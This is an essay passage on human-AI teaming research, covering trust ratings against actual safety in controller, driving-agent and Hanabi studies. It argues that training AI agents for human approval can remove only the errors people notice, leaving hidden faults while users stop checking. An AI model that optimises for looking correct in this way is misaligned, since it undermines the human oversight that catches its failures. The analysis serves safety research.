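In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) measured trust and performance together in an experiment with 19 people. The participants used a NASA simulation of a demanding control job, in which they had to track a moving target, watch gauges, keep fuel tanks at the right level and answer radio calls. The researchers call their controllers "robot teammates", but each was a program that could take over one task at a time.

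The rule-based controller stepped in when it estimated that the person was overloaded. The RL controller had learned from recorded sessions which tasks to take over and when. A fine-tuned version kept learning during the session. Each participant worked with the rule-based controller and one of the other two, in random order, and rated their trust and workload from 1 to 5.

| | Rule-based | RL | Fine-tuned RL |
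| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Workload | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Gauge and light failures | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Fuel failures | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Radio failures | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |

People trusted the RL controller most, unlike the Hanabi players in 2021, who trusted the rule-based agent more. People in this trial had much less to interpret than the Hanabi players, since a coloured bar showed which task the program had taken over. The trial was small, with only nine or ten people per learned controller if random assignment produced equal groups, so the ranking could change in a larger trial.

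The fuel task is more worrying, because teams with the most trusted controller failed at it almost twice as often as teams with the least trusted one. A well-calibrated user would trust the RL controller with the gauges and watch the fuel herself. Singh and colleagues asked for one trust rating per controller after each level of workload, not one per task, so the ratings can't show whether anyone knew to do this.

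### A partner people like may not be safe

The fuel result illustrates the main objection to drawing safety lessons from these experiments, which is that many of them measure what people like, and people can like a dangerous partner. The Dota 2 commentator Sheever was delighted by an AI teammate that followed her into a bad decision and died.

Driving like a human doesn't guarantee safety either. In the comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues, a pure imitation model called SMART drove most like people. It scored 0.755 for realism, against 0.725 for self-play with 30 minutes of human data, but it caused collisions more than twice as often (1.6% against 0.7%).

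*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which legible motion increased people's trust, comfort and sense of safety. But legible motion only makes a robot's goal easier to recognise, and the goal may still be wrong, such as reaching for the wrong cup.

Training agents for approval could make things worse. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* proposes basing rewards on traits that predict people's ratings, and suggests that agents should avoid moves people may perceive as irrational. Removing moves that are actually bad, such as discarding a card known to be playable, does no harm, but a reward based on people's opinions discourages only the mistakes they notice.

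Suppose a system makes ten errors in a thousand actions, and a wary user catches eight of them, so two do damage. Training then removes the five most obvious errors. The system now looks faultless, so the user stops checking, and all five remaining errors do damage. The team has become less safe even though the system has improved, because the user had kept checking because of the obvious errors.

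This is a good reason not to treat ratings as a measure of safety, but it doesn't refute the argument from games. That argument depends on whether people can predict what a partner will do, and researchers can test this without asking whether people like the partner. They can pause a recording, ask viewers what the machine will do next, and count the correct answers. Ratings still matter because people may switch off a safe system that they can't stand.

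### Measuring reliance before an accident does

PlusAI (2026), a company that develops self-driving trucks, describes a safety layer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is separate from the company's self-play-trained planner and checks each plan for collisions before the truck acts. This is the company's own account, and it includes no test results. Such a check can block a dangerous plan even if the plan looks convincing, but a plan that passes can still confuse other drivers. For example, a truck could stop on a main road to let traffic from a side road go first without hitting anything, but the driver behind may not expect it to stop.

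Tests with people would find such problems. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality, where a misunderstanding would injure nobody. The 63 junctions from Tartu would make a good first test. A person would drive on the main road, and researchers would record how often the person braked for a car that should have waited and how often they braked too late.

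Researchers could then report reliance errors for each task next to the ratings, counting how often people relied on the system when it failed and how often they overrode it when it was right. The two counts should stay separate because the errors differ in severity. Braking for no reason is usually a nuisance, but failing to brake can kill someone. In the NASA simulation, researchers would ask about trust in each task and log whether people checked the fuel when the controller had left it to them.

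Developers can also warn users about good moves that look like mistakes. SmartBot will play cards that its partner thinks SmartBot can't identify, which looks like reckless guessing to someone who doesn't know the trick. One sentence before the game would explain it. The warning has to be specific, because users who hear only that the system sometimes does strange things for good reasons may excuse a real fault.

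Warnings also reach only the people who use a system. A pedestrian at a crosswalk hasn't read the car's manual and didn't choose to rely on the car. The designer therefore has to make the car follow conventions that pedestrians already know, or make it safe even when they misjudge what it will do.
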